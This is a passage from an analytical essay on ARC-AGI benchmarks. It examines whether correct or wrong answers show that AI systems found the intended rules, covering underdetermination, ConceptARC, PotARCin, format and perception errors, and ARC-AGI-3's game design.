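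The original model was run offline, but nobody outside the company that built it knows how many ARC-like puzzles it had been trained on. As with the commercial models, it is therefore unclear whether its score of 42.36% came from solving kinds of puzzle that were new to it.

A smaller entry avoids part of this problem. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is over four times TRM's score on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles. The model started without knowledge from the internet, but its developers may still have trained it on synthetic puzzles.

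AlexNot, the solver with no neural network, has not been trained on lookalike puzzles. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the same leaderboard, slightly above the 28.96% that Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC's released model alone. Such scores vary between runs, so adding AlexNot may have made little difference.

Researchers should be able to find out how much the 2026 winners depended on practice. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page states that teams must publish their solutions to receive a prize. Researchers can therefore retrain the winning systems without any synthetic puzzles they used, or leave certain combinations of steps out of the training and then test the systems on puzzles that need those combinations. If a system still scored close to 90%, practice on similar puzzles could hardly explain its score. The experiment would be less conclusive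 for a system built on a large open model, because researchers could not remove what the model had learned before the team downloaded it.

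## Whether a correct answer shows that the intended rule was found

A system can solve a puzzle that is new to it without finding the intended rule. In the puzzle with the blue block, for example, a solver using the length rule would sometimes produce the correct grid. The fourth premise is that such cases are rare enough that a correct grid is good evidence that the system found the intended rule.

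No finite set of examples fits only one rule, which philosophers call underdetermination. Many of the rival rules are silly, such as one that agrees with the intended rule except on grids with exactly 29 columns, but others are reasonable. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents programs that generate new examples for all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. To write them, Hodel had to decide how far each rule should extend. He concedes that a puzzle's true rule is "not well-defined", and he aimed for the broadest version that most people could still apply within three guesses after seeing only the original examples.

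### Two rules for the same examples

The ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle a85d4709 has three-by-three grids with one grey cell in each row. In the output, each row is a single colour that depends on where its grey cell was. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) use this puzzle in *PotARCin* to show how a rule can extend beyond its examples. Hodel's program makes grids of other widths, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to the region that contains the grey cell.

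Another rule that fits the examples uses the edges of the grid. A row takes the first colour if its grey cell touches the left edge, the third colour if it touches the right edge, and the second colour otherwise. In the grids below, 5 is grey and the letters A, B and C stand for the three colours.

```
Original width
Input      Regions    Edges
0 0 5      C C C      C C C
0 5 0      B B B      B B B
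5 0 0      A A A      A A A

Twice as wide
Input            Regions          Edges
0 5 0 0 0 0      A A A A A A      B B B B B B
0 0 0 5 0 0      B B B B B B      B B B B B B
0 0 0 0 0 5      C C C C C C      C C C C C C
```

In the wider grid, the two rules give different outputs for the top row, where the grey cell is in the left third but does not touch the edge. In the original format, each of the three rows has three possible positions for its grey cell, which makes 27 possible inputs. Both rules give the same output for all 27, so a test input in that format cannot show which rule a solver used.

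*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) formalizes this. Let T be the original task and S the set of inputs it covers. A wider task T* covers a larger set that contains S, and T*(s) = T(s) for every s in S. The region rule and the edge rule are both wider versions of the same T, so examples from S give no reason to prefer either.

Moffitt's own programs generate examples that stay close to the originals. To compare these examples with Hodel's, he ran programs from BARC, the earlier puzzle-generating project, that implement the original rules. They succeeded on 100% of Moffitt's examples and 3.7% of Hodel's. Beger and colleagues got a similar result with programs written by language models, which scored roughly 3% on Hodel's wider examples. Failing on such examples is therefore poor evidence that a solver misunderstood a puzzle, since someone who has only seen three-by-three grids, for example, has little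 reason to think about thirds of a row.

People usually settle on the same rule because they prefer simple ones. Ferré (2023), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*, built this preference into a solver that looks for the shortest description of the grids, and reports that its solutions resemble people's. But the length of a description depends on the vocabulary used. "The cells with the largest number" is a simple description for a system that receives colours as digits, and would not occur to a person looking at coloured squares.

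### Many puzzles for one idea

In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues argued that a correct answer to one counting puzzle does not show that a solver can count, since another strategy might give the same grid. They therefore created ConceptARC, a set of puzzles grouped by concept, and made the ten puzzles for each concept as different as they could. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another it keeps the lines with the same orientation, and in a third it compares the two halves of a grid and copies both if they are identical. A shortcut that works on one of these is unlikely to work on the others.

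Averaged over ConceptARC's 16 concepts, people solved 91% of the test inputs, the program that won the 2020 ARC contest solved 51%, and GPT-4 solved 19%. That contest's winner and runner-up had finished two percentage points apart on the hidden ARC puzzles, but Moskvichev and colleagues found a gap of about 23 points between them on ConceptARC.

Allowing three guesses makes the human figure somewhat generous. The researchers also excluded 67 of the 482 people they recruited, mostly for giving empty or nonsensical explanations. A few ConceptARC puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, and solvers can get a few others right by copying the input.

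A solver could still get all three of a puzzle's test inputs right by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs. The best model they tested, the open-model Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

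These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly one correct grid indicates that the model found the rule. Only about 37% of the model's correct grids came from puzzles in which it got every input right. The rest came from puzzles in which it failed at least one other input that followed the same rule. Some of those failures must be slips by a model that had the right rule, because a solver that applies a rule correctly 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. Ambiguous puzzles are a less likely explanation, because the researchers checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

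The same study included a small network trained from scratch on the demonstration pairs. It solved all ten test inputs in 2% of the puzzles when given three pairs per puzzle and in 58% when given 24, well ahead of every language model in the study. A network that starts with no knowledge needs far more than three examples to rule out other rules that fit them, whereas a person or a language model has to rule them out with priors.

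Mondorf and colleagues then looked for traces of the rule in Qwen3.5-27B by recording its internal activity at the end of the demonstration pairs and comparing it across puzzles. Puzzles with the same action, such as moving or recolouring objects, had more similar activity than puzzles with different actions in up to 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual features lowered this only to 71.6%. The model's activity therefore contained information about the action beyond the grids' appearance, but the researchers did not test whether the model used that information to produce its answers.

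The signal was much weaker, at 57.7%, for the part of the rule that selects which objects to change. Many shortcuts involve that part. For example, a solver that recolours the longest object instead of the largest performs the right action but selects the object by the wrong property.

### Asking models for their rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the 480 test inputs in ConceptARC to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked the models to state the rule along with each output grid. Each model had one attempt per input. The researchers compared the models' rules with those that people had written in the 2023 study after solving the same puzzles.

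The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the puzzle author's idea, an unintended rule fits all the demonstration pairs in some other way, and an incorrect rule fails to fit at least one of them. The sorting takes some judgement, but when four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on an average of 84.8% of the rules.

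In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted every demonstration pair by coincidence but then produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 took the least frequent colours, sorted them by digit and chose the second, which happened to be right.

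When the models received the grids as digits and could use Python, o3 solved 76% of the test inputs, slightly more than the 73% that people solved on their first attempt. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because another 19% of people's correct answers had a missing or unclear rule. If those answers are excluded, the share with a wrong rule rises to 9%. If all of them came from a wrong rule, the share would be 26%, close to the figure for o3. That assumption is extreme, but the uncertainty makes the comparison with people weaker than the classification of the models' own rules. People also saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use number tricks if they had to work from digits.

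The researchers repeated the test with images of the grids. The table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The rule figures for text are calculated from the percentages in the study.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
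| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When puzzles were given as text, the standard ARC score overstated how often o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the intended rules, but not how often Claude Sonnet 4 did, since it found about as many intended rules as it produced correct grids. When puzzles were given as images, the score understated how often all three models found the intended rules, largely because the models misread the grids.

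A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. In the text condition, the rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of the cases that the researchers could assess, so the two parts of an answer were usually consistent. However, when Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test inputs three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the inputs, although its overall rates stayed stable. The same model can therefore find the intended rule for a puzzle in one run and a shortcut in the next.

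In a further experiment that does not rely on stated rules, the researchers replaced the ten digits in the public ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. No intended rule depends on the digits, so a solver that uses only intended rules should do equally well with symbols. The model's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%.

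Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC puzzles has made the model dependent on the usual digits, and that the model may also use numerical shortcuts. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that unusual symbols make a grid harder to read. Beger and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and it covers one model at medium reasoning effort.

### Five uses of one rule

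Another way to test whether a system has a rule is to have it use the rule in a different task. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues used the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases in which a language model answers test questions about a concept correctly without the understanding that the answers suggest. Their argument, as Beger and colleagues explain it, is that a test of understanding works only if models that misunderstand a concept do so in the same ways as people. A model that misunderstands it differently can pass the test and still fail closely related questions that a person who passed would get right. Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such failures by asking models that could define a concept to recognise, produce and edit examples of it.

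PotARCin applies this idea to the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. A model sees the usual demonstration pairs and has to use the rule in five ways.

| Use | The model's job | Requirement for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Express the rule as a Python program | Right outputs for the original pairs and about 300 generated ones |
| Judge | Decide which of five new pairs follow the rule | All five decisions right |
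| Make | Produce a new pair that follows the rule | A reference program turns the new input into the new output |
| Repair | Correct a faulty pair without changing it too much | The reference program accepts the repaired pair |
| Run backwards | Find an input that would give a certain output | The reference program turns that input into the output |

The five models scored between 63% and 89% on ordinary output grids, but each passed all five uses on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which they judge to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. The models passed all five uses on 1% to 8% of these.

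| Model | ARC-AGI-1: output grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five uses | New puzzles: output grid | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

The models also rank differently on the five uses than on output grids. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score for output grids on ARC-AGI-1 but passed all five uses almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly level on output grids but 20 points apart on the five uses. The models therefore differ in some way that output-grid accuracy doesn't measure.

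On the new puzzles, the models did worst at writing the program, succeeding 6% to 25% of the time. Few of the failures were programming errors, since about 85% of the failed programs, on both sets of puzzles, ran but returned a wrong grid.

### How much of the drop is misunderstanding

Requiring five passes would lower the score of any solver that sometimes makes mistakes. A solver that passed each use 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only 33% of the time. Multiplying GPT-5.4's five separate scores gives 34.0%, the result expected if its errors were independent, but its actual result was 46.6%. The other models also scored higher than they would have with independent errors, so each tended to fail several uses of the same hard puzzles.

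To find out whether the variety of uses mattered, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it repeatedly. Trying each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant, and they take it as a reason to test several uses. But most of the failures would have appeared with repeated questions of the same kind. When they left out making new pairs, where results varied most, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, at least, the main problem was that the model was unreliable, whatever the use.

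Scores were also lower because the researchers generally used low reasoning effort to limit the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five uses on 37.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a reasoning budget and 21.8% without one. All five models are also older than GPT-6.2 and its current rivals, which make far fewer errors on ARC-AGI-2, so the percentages don't describe today's best systems.

There is no formal human comparison for the five uses. At least one team member other than the author had solved each of the new puzzles, but only by producing the output grid. Most people who can do that could not write the rule in Python, and they might also make mistakes judging five pairs in a row or running a rule backwards. The missing comparison matters more here than in an ordinary test of models, because the argument about Potemkin understanding depends on what people who grasp a rule can do with it.

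Tasks that ask a model to judge whether a pair follows the rule are particularly difficult to score, because the answer key is based on the intended rule. A pair that breaks that rule may follow another one that fits the demonstration pairs equally well. A model whose judgment is marked wrong may therefore have reasoned correctly from the examples it has.

PotARCin found that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. A program states a rule exactly, so the researchers could compare each model's program with the answers the same model gave when it judged pairs, made pairs or ran the rule backwards. They used only programs that gave the right outputs for the puzzle's original pairs. On ARC-AGI-1, these programs agreed with 99.1% of the model's correct answers on the other tasks, but with only 21.1% of its wrong ones. The model therefore contradicted its own program in almost four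 fifths of these errors.

The researchers were bound to find a great deal of disagreement because they had selected correct programs and wrong answers, and a program that captures the intended rule perfectly can never agree with a wrong answer. The share of the other answers that were wrong in the first place is more informative. Adding up the study's counts gives about 9% on ARC-AGI-1 and 24% on the new puzzles.

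Each question also started a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier program and had to work out the rule again from the examples. A contradiction may therefore mean only that the model found the rule once and missed it the next time. Similarly, GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. To show that a model breaks a rule it currently holds, researchers would have to ask all the questions in one conversation, with the program still visible.

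The 21.1% of errors that did match the program are better evidence of unintended rules. In those cases, the program passed the puzzle's original pairs but departed from the intended rule elsewhere, giving the same wrong answer that the model had given separately. The model apparently followed the same unintended rule both times. These cases make up about 2% of all the answers the researchers compared with correct programs on ARC-AGI-1.

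### Shortcuts that fail and shortcuts that always work

Unintended rules threaten the fourth premise less when scores are very high, because most of them sometimes fail. Across the three models in the 2025 study, when the models worked from text, unintended rules led to the right grid about half the time and intended rules 89% of the time. GPT-6.2 gets only 1.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles wrong. If its unintended rules also fail about half the time, as the older models' did, it can be using them on no more than about 3% of the puzzles.

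This limit is rough because ARC allows two attempts, so a solver can submit one grid for each of two rival rules, and because a stronger model may find shortcuts that fail less often. Even so, a score of 98% is much better evidence that a system finds the intended rules than a score of 60%, because at 60%, a large share of the correct grids could come from unintended rules that happened to work.

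Shortcuts also differ in how well they generalize. A program that stores the known output grids and prints them is at one extreme, because its stored answers are useless for new inputs. Moffitt expected such entries in a 2025 Google contest for the shortest programs that solve ARC puzzles, so he tested every entry on hundreds of generated examples per puzzle.

Claude Sonnet 4 found a shortcut that works in many more cases. One puzzle asked for the colour of the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. The model chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, since the other shapes cover part of the bottom one. According to Beger and colleagues, this would have given the right answer for all of ConceptARC's test inputs for that puzzle. It would fail on a pile with a thin, sparse shape on top.

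The difference between a shortcut and a rule is not always clear. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed magenta cells that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers counted this as an unintended rule, although being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is a good definition of "outside". Its weakness is that it works on individual cells instead of whole objects, so it would leave behind the middle cell of a solid three-by-three magenta square.

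If a shortcut gives the same output as the intended rule for every possible input, the two can't be distinguished by their outputs, and for most practical purposes the difference doesn't matter. Two programs that sort every list correctly, for example, are equally good at sorting even if they use different methods. But the difference does matter to the claim that a score measures the composition of core knowledge, because a solver that picks out an object by the digit for its colour has not used the object's position, even if colour and position always go together.

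Whether a rule works on "every" input also depends on which inputs are included. The edge rule and the region rule for a85d4709 both always work on three-by-three grids with one grey cell per row. On wider grids, one of them must be wrong about some rows, and the original examples are not enough to tell which.

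## Whether a wrong answer shows a failure to reason

The fifth premise is that a wrong grid shows that the system could not find the rule. This premise mattered most while AI systems were failing most of the puzzles, because many people took those failures as evidence that the systems could not reason. But a system may also misread the grid, or find the rule and apply it incorrectly. Language models are prone to both errors because they usually receive the puzzle in a form that people never work with.

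### A line in a picture and in text

People see an ARC puzzle as coloured squares, while a language model usually gets rows of digits. Here is an invented grid with a vertical green line (3) and a horizontal blue line (1), followed by the same digits in the order a model receives them.

```
0 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 1 0 0

000300 000300 000300 000300 000000 111100
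```

The blue line is easy to find in the text because it appears as four 1s side by side. The 3s of the green line are six apart, at positions 4, 10, 16 and 22. To recognise them as a vertical line, the model has to detect that this spacing equals the width of the grid. In a grid with seven columns, the same spacing would make a diagonal. In a grid 30 cells wide, two vertically adjacent cells can be 60 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) apart.

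According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, ARC uses small grids and few colours to keep perceptual difficulty low. But this mainly helps solvers that see the grids as pictures. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024), GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 very simple ARC puzzles given as text, and how well it picked out objects depended heavily on the order of the digits.

### Four sources of error

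A solver can go wrong in four ways on the invented puzzle in which the largest object takes the colour of the smallest. The test grid has a green square of nine cells, a line of five light blue cells and a single magenta cell.

| Source of error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the grid | The solver overlooks the magenta cell | The square turns light blue |
| Finding the rule | The solver thinks the longest object changes colour | The line turns magenta |
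| Applying the rule | The solver knows the rule but takes the line for the smallest object | The square turns light blue |
| Writing the output | The solver leaves out a row | The grid has six rows instead of seven |

Only the solver with the length rule has failed to find the correct rule. The solver that overlooks a cell and the one that compares the sizes wrongly produce the same grid, so the cause of an error can't always be identified from the output alone. The sources of error also affect one another, since a solver that misreads the demonstration pairs may never find the correct rule.

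A wrong answer can still give clues about the solver's reasoning. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructs wrong answers as programs that differ slightly from the correct one. In the ARC puzzle 7fe24cdd, the solver has to arrange four copies of the input in a square, turning each a further 90 degrees. One wrong answer matched a program that left out the turns, and another matched a program that used reflections instead. A third matched the correct rule applied to only part of the input, which suggests that the solver understood the rule. This is an inference, because more than one program can produce the same grid, whether right or wrong.

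### The effect of grid size

Just after OpenAI announced o3's ARC results in December 2024, Bober-Irizar (writing as anokas) published *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, which sorted puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above 512 cells. For o3, that threshold was higher, at perhaps 4,096 cells. In a study where about ten online workers tried each puzzle, people's success rates did not depend on grid size, so the larger puzzles were probably not harder to reason about.

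Most of the puzzles have about 1,024 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle that size will gain many points at once, even if it is no better at finding rules than before.

Bober-Irizar also tested the effect directly by doubling every row and column, which turns each cell into a block of four. The picture hardly changes when shown at the same size on a screen. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 39 puzzles in their original form, but only 8 of those (21%) when they were enlarged. Luck explains some of the loss, because ARC Prize had previously recorded o1-mini solving 57 puzzles, and the 39 were the only ones (68%) it solved again at their original size.

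The experiment separates the difficulty of the rule from the size of the grid fairly well, but it doesn't separate errors in seeing the input from errors in writing the output, because the enlarged output also has four times as many cells. Even with 99.9% accuracy per cell, a model making independent errors would get about 10% of 100-cell grids and 33% of 400-cell grids wrong. In several of its failures, o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. The word "perception" in the article's title is therefore too narrow for its evidence.

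### Treating the puzzles as pictures

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, did without text and treated each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. Their system works as follows:

1. It enlarges the input grid by a random whole number and places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells.
2. A vision transformer, a network designed for images, reads the canvas in patches of two by two cells and predicts the colour of every output cell.
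3. Before the test, the network trains on the 400 public training puzzles, with 1,000 extra examples of each from Hodel's programs.
4. For each new puzzle, it does about 70 seconds of test-time training.
5. It answers the test input from 510 differently scaled and placed views and submits the two most common grids.

The 18-million-parameter network scored 54.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, about ten points more than TRM, the small recursive network also trained only on ARC puzzles. Combining several networks raised the score to 60.4%. On ARC-AGI-2, the single network scored 8.3% and the combination 11.1%, so a better way of taking in the grid was far from enough to solve the harder puzzles.

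Hu and colleagues also removed the features that suit the network to images, such as two-dimensional positions and training on grids of different scales. Together, these features accounted for 27.7 of the 54.5 points. The same network reads the grid, infers the change and draws the output without producing an explicit rule, so this result doesn't show that half of its success depends on seeing. Some of the features may also help it find rules. For example, recognizing that an enlarged figure is still the same figure is part of ARC's geometry priors as well as part of vision.

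The voting is better evidence about slips. From a single view, the network got 35.9% of the puzzles right at the first attempt. Voting across the views raised this to 49.8%, removing about a fifth of the errors. The network's weights, and so what it had learned about the rules, did not change. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gain is so large because a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

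*Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) presents a successor to this system that adds language, based on the hypothesis that vision is better at picking out patterns and language is better at formulating rules.

### Testing the steps separately

Researchers can test a model's perception separately from its reasoning by asking it to describe a grid before it looks for a rule. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) did this in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* with nine text and image versions of the same grids, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given one grid as unspaced rows of digits, the model placed a green cell one column too far to the right. Given the same grid column by column, it placed two other cells one row too high. Writing a grid by rows splits up its columns, and vice versa, so both errors were in the direction that the text had split up.

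The model's description of a grid scored 61 out of 100 for accuracy when the rows were written without spaces, and 100 when the same rows were written as bracketed lists with commas. Images caused different errors. The model divides an image into patches, and when several cells fell within one patch, it sometimes described a single cell as a two-by-two square.

This design separates seeing the grid from finding the rule unusually well, because the model was given only an input grid, with no output from which to infer a rule. But people who knew the puzzles decided which features counted and how much, so the scores partly measure whether the model picked out the features the rule would need. The study was also small, with five puzzles and mostly one run per setting. When Wen and colleagues repeated one image setting, its score on one puzzle fell from 90 to 50.

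Giving the solving model a description of the grid also makes any improvement hard to interpret, because the description may have helped the model to see the grid or revealed part of the rule. Anyone who describes a grid as "a large blue block, a green L and a single red cell" has already divided it into objects and hinted at their sizes, which is much of the work in the puzzle about the largest and smallest objects.

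*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang et al., 2025) tested finding the rule separately from applying it. A model first saw the demonstration pairs, as text or as images, and wrote down the rule. The same model then received the written rule and produced the output grid. The table gives the share of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 that each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | Find from text, apply to text | Find from images, apply to text | Find from images, apply to images |
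|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Images helped all three models find rules, though a gain of three points is only 12 puzzles. In one case, GPT-4o inferred from text that the rule was to select the most frequent number, but from images it found the correct rule, which was to keep the large connected blocks.

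The loss from applying rules to images was much larger. Given the same written rules, o4-mini scored 20.5 points lower when the grids were images instead of text, losing 45% of its correct answers. These additional errors are not evidence that it failed to find the rule, because it had solved that many more puzzles using the same rules with text grids. Beger and colleagues also found that models given images often stated the intended rule but still produced the wrong grid.

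Even this separation is incomplete, because the model received the demonstration pairs again in the second stage and could correct a poor rule or misunderstand a good one. Applying a rule to an image also combines reading the test input, making the change and writing the output.

A misreading found in a failed attempt may not have caused the failure. Kanade and Ganu (2026) report in *Do You See Me* that models that accept images sometimes answer correctly despite misreading important parts of the picture. To blame misreadings for failures, a researcher would have to show that they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones, or that correcting them changes the result.

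Giving a model the picture does not make the test fair either. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), which uses spatial puzzles from outside ARC, a Qwen3 model solved about 10% of the puzzles from text alone but only 2.8% when it also received images.

A stricter test is whether a system still fails when it can choose among formats. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that tries text, images and code, generates up to 29 candidate answers for each test input and selects among them. It failed on 39 test inputs from the public evaluation set. For 17 of these, it had produced the correct grid but selected another, which is a source of error that a solver with a single answer doesn't have. For 21, none of the candidates was correct in any format. (It stopped too early on the remaining one.)

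The format is unlikely to explain those 21 failures. According to the paper, models tend to shorten a long chain of steps instead of carrying out all of it. That could still be a failure to apply a rule, but it is much closer than skipping a row to a failure of composition, the skill ARC-AGI-2 was meant to test.

### Whether seeing is part of the ability

Some critics think the format makes ARC a poor test of reasoning in language models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) classes it as a test of perceptual analogy and notes that people group the cells effortlessly, after 500 million years of visual evolution. The puzzles leave out language, a choice meant to make them fair to people, and this may put language models at an unfair disadvantage.

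However, a solver may need the demonstration pairs to decide what counts as an object, so grouping the cells can be part of the reasoning. The same is true of Bongard problems, picture puzzles from 1970 in which the solver has to work out what distinguishes two groups of images. The answer may depend on a feature the solver has never had a reason to look for, such as a narrow "neck" in a shape. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) argues that the essence of these problems is to define new perceptual features for each one.

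This reply works well for errors in judging which features matter. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle with the colour legend, a solver that never considers the holes in the grey shapes has missed part of the rule, and it would be odd to blame that on poor perception. But the reply does not cover a model that puts a green cell in the wrong column, because reading a cell's position involves no choice of features. A person looking at the picture does it without effort.

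Studies that use "perception" for errors of both perception and reasoning can easily overstate how many failures come from perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), for instance, attributes most of the points its system lost on ARC-AGI-3 to perception, but it counts wrong beliefs about a game's rules as misperceptions.

Bober-Irizar asked whether the trouble with large grids lay with the test or the models, since one could reasonably expect a generally intelligent system to handle them. The best models now solve nearly all the static puzzles from text, so presenting grids as rows of digits doesn't always prevent a model from solving them. This success doesn't explain why earlier models failed, because newer models may be better at reading grids, finding rules, avoiding slips, or all three.

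### How to read the early low scores

A low score shows that a system could not reliably produce a perfect output grid from the demonstration pairs. How much this tells us about its ability to find the rules depends on the system and the puzzles.

A wrong answer is the weakest evidence of a failure to reason when it comes from a language model from before late 2024, because those models had trouble with any large grid. Their scores probably understate how many rules they could find, and the jump in scores with o3 probably overstates how much rule-finding improved.

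Later failures on ARC-AGI-2 are more informative. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Both versions use the same format and maximum grid size, so a model that reads and writes nine out of ten grids correctly in the first is unlikely to fail almost half of the second mainly because of the format. Larger grids within that limit could explain part of the drop, but most of it more likely comes from ARC-AGI-2's longer and more conditional rules.

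The premise that a wrong answer shows a failure to reason holds best for programs that search through hand-written operations. These programs receive the exact colour and position of every cell, and they apply a rule without error once they have found it. When FairlySymbolic failed a task on ARC-AGI-2, it therefore almost certainly had not found the right program. A language model with the same score might have found many more of the rules but made errors in carrying them out.

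## ARC-AGI-3, where the rules must be found by acting

A static ARC puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start, and the task is always to produce the right output grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must gather the evidence by acting, without being told what counts as winning. Its score depends on how well it explores, how much it remembers, and whether it can combine ideas. A low score therefore has even more possible causes than a low score on the static puzzles.

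### A game without instructions

Each game is a series of levels. At every turn, the player receives one 64-by-64 grid, called a frame, and chooses one action. The ARC Prize Foundation allows at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns except in short animations that follow an action, so the games don't test reflexes. The official prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

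In an invented game of this kind, four keys move a blue square. The first level ends when the square reaches a white cell. In the second, a red wall blocks the way, but stepping on a red tile turns the square red, and a red square can pass through red walls. The third level adds a grey block that slides when pushed. In the fourth, the grey block covers the red tile, so the player has to push the block away, then change colour, then go through the wall.

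In ARC-AGI-3, unlike in static ARC puzzles, the player encounters each part of the rule separately before having to combine the parts. The puzzles of Mondorf and colleagues are similar in this respect.

However, a player in the fourth level has to remember what it learned in the second. A player that has forgotten what the red tile does will fail even if it is good at combining rules.

### How the designers made composition the difficulty

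The Foundation set up its own game studio to make the games, and its design rules make composition the main source of difficulty. Every game must have several mechanics, or rules for how things behave. Designers may not just make a single mechanic bigger or harder. Later levels must require the player to combine concepts from earlier ones. The games use only core knowledge, as the Foundation defines it, and should not resemble existing video games.

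Random play must not get far either. The designers ran random players for up to a million steps to check that they could not beat any level after the first. They also aimed for games in which a random player wins a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They tolerate some lucky wins on the first level, which is a deliberately easy tutorial. In ls20, for example, a random player wins it once in 355 tries.

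More selective search can still succeed, as it did in a preview contest in the summer of 2025. The winning program, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the frame. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, which built a map of the frames it had seen, scored 6.71%. Both programs tried as many actions as they could so that they might reach a win by chance. StochasticGoose's score collapsed once the organisers began to score players on how few actions they used. The Tufa Labs team discusses why in an interview on Tim Scarfe's podcast.

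That change addresses a weakness of the static puzzles, whose scores do not show how many wrong combinations a system tried. In ARC-AGI-3, a player uses up actions whenever it tests a wrong idea in the game, though it can still test ideas in its reasoning without using any.

The designers also check that no two games are too similar. Two games are too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each separate solution has 1,000 lines, the games fail the check when a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both. If the two solutions have 600 lines in common, a joint program needs about 1,400, so the games pass.

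The check therefore catches near-copies but allows two games to share most of their parts. This suits a test of composition, where the novelty should lie in how the parts fit together. But the check can miss a small game contained in a larger one. If the shortest solutions to the two games have 500 and 1,500 lines, a program that solves both can't be as short as 1,000 lines, because the larger game alone takes 1,500.

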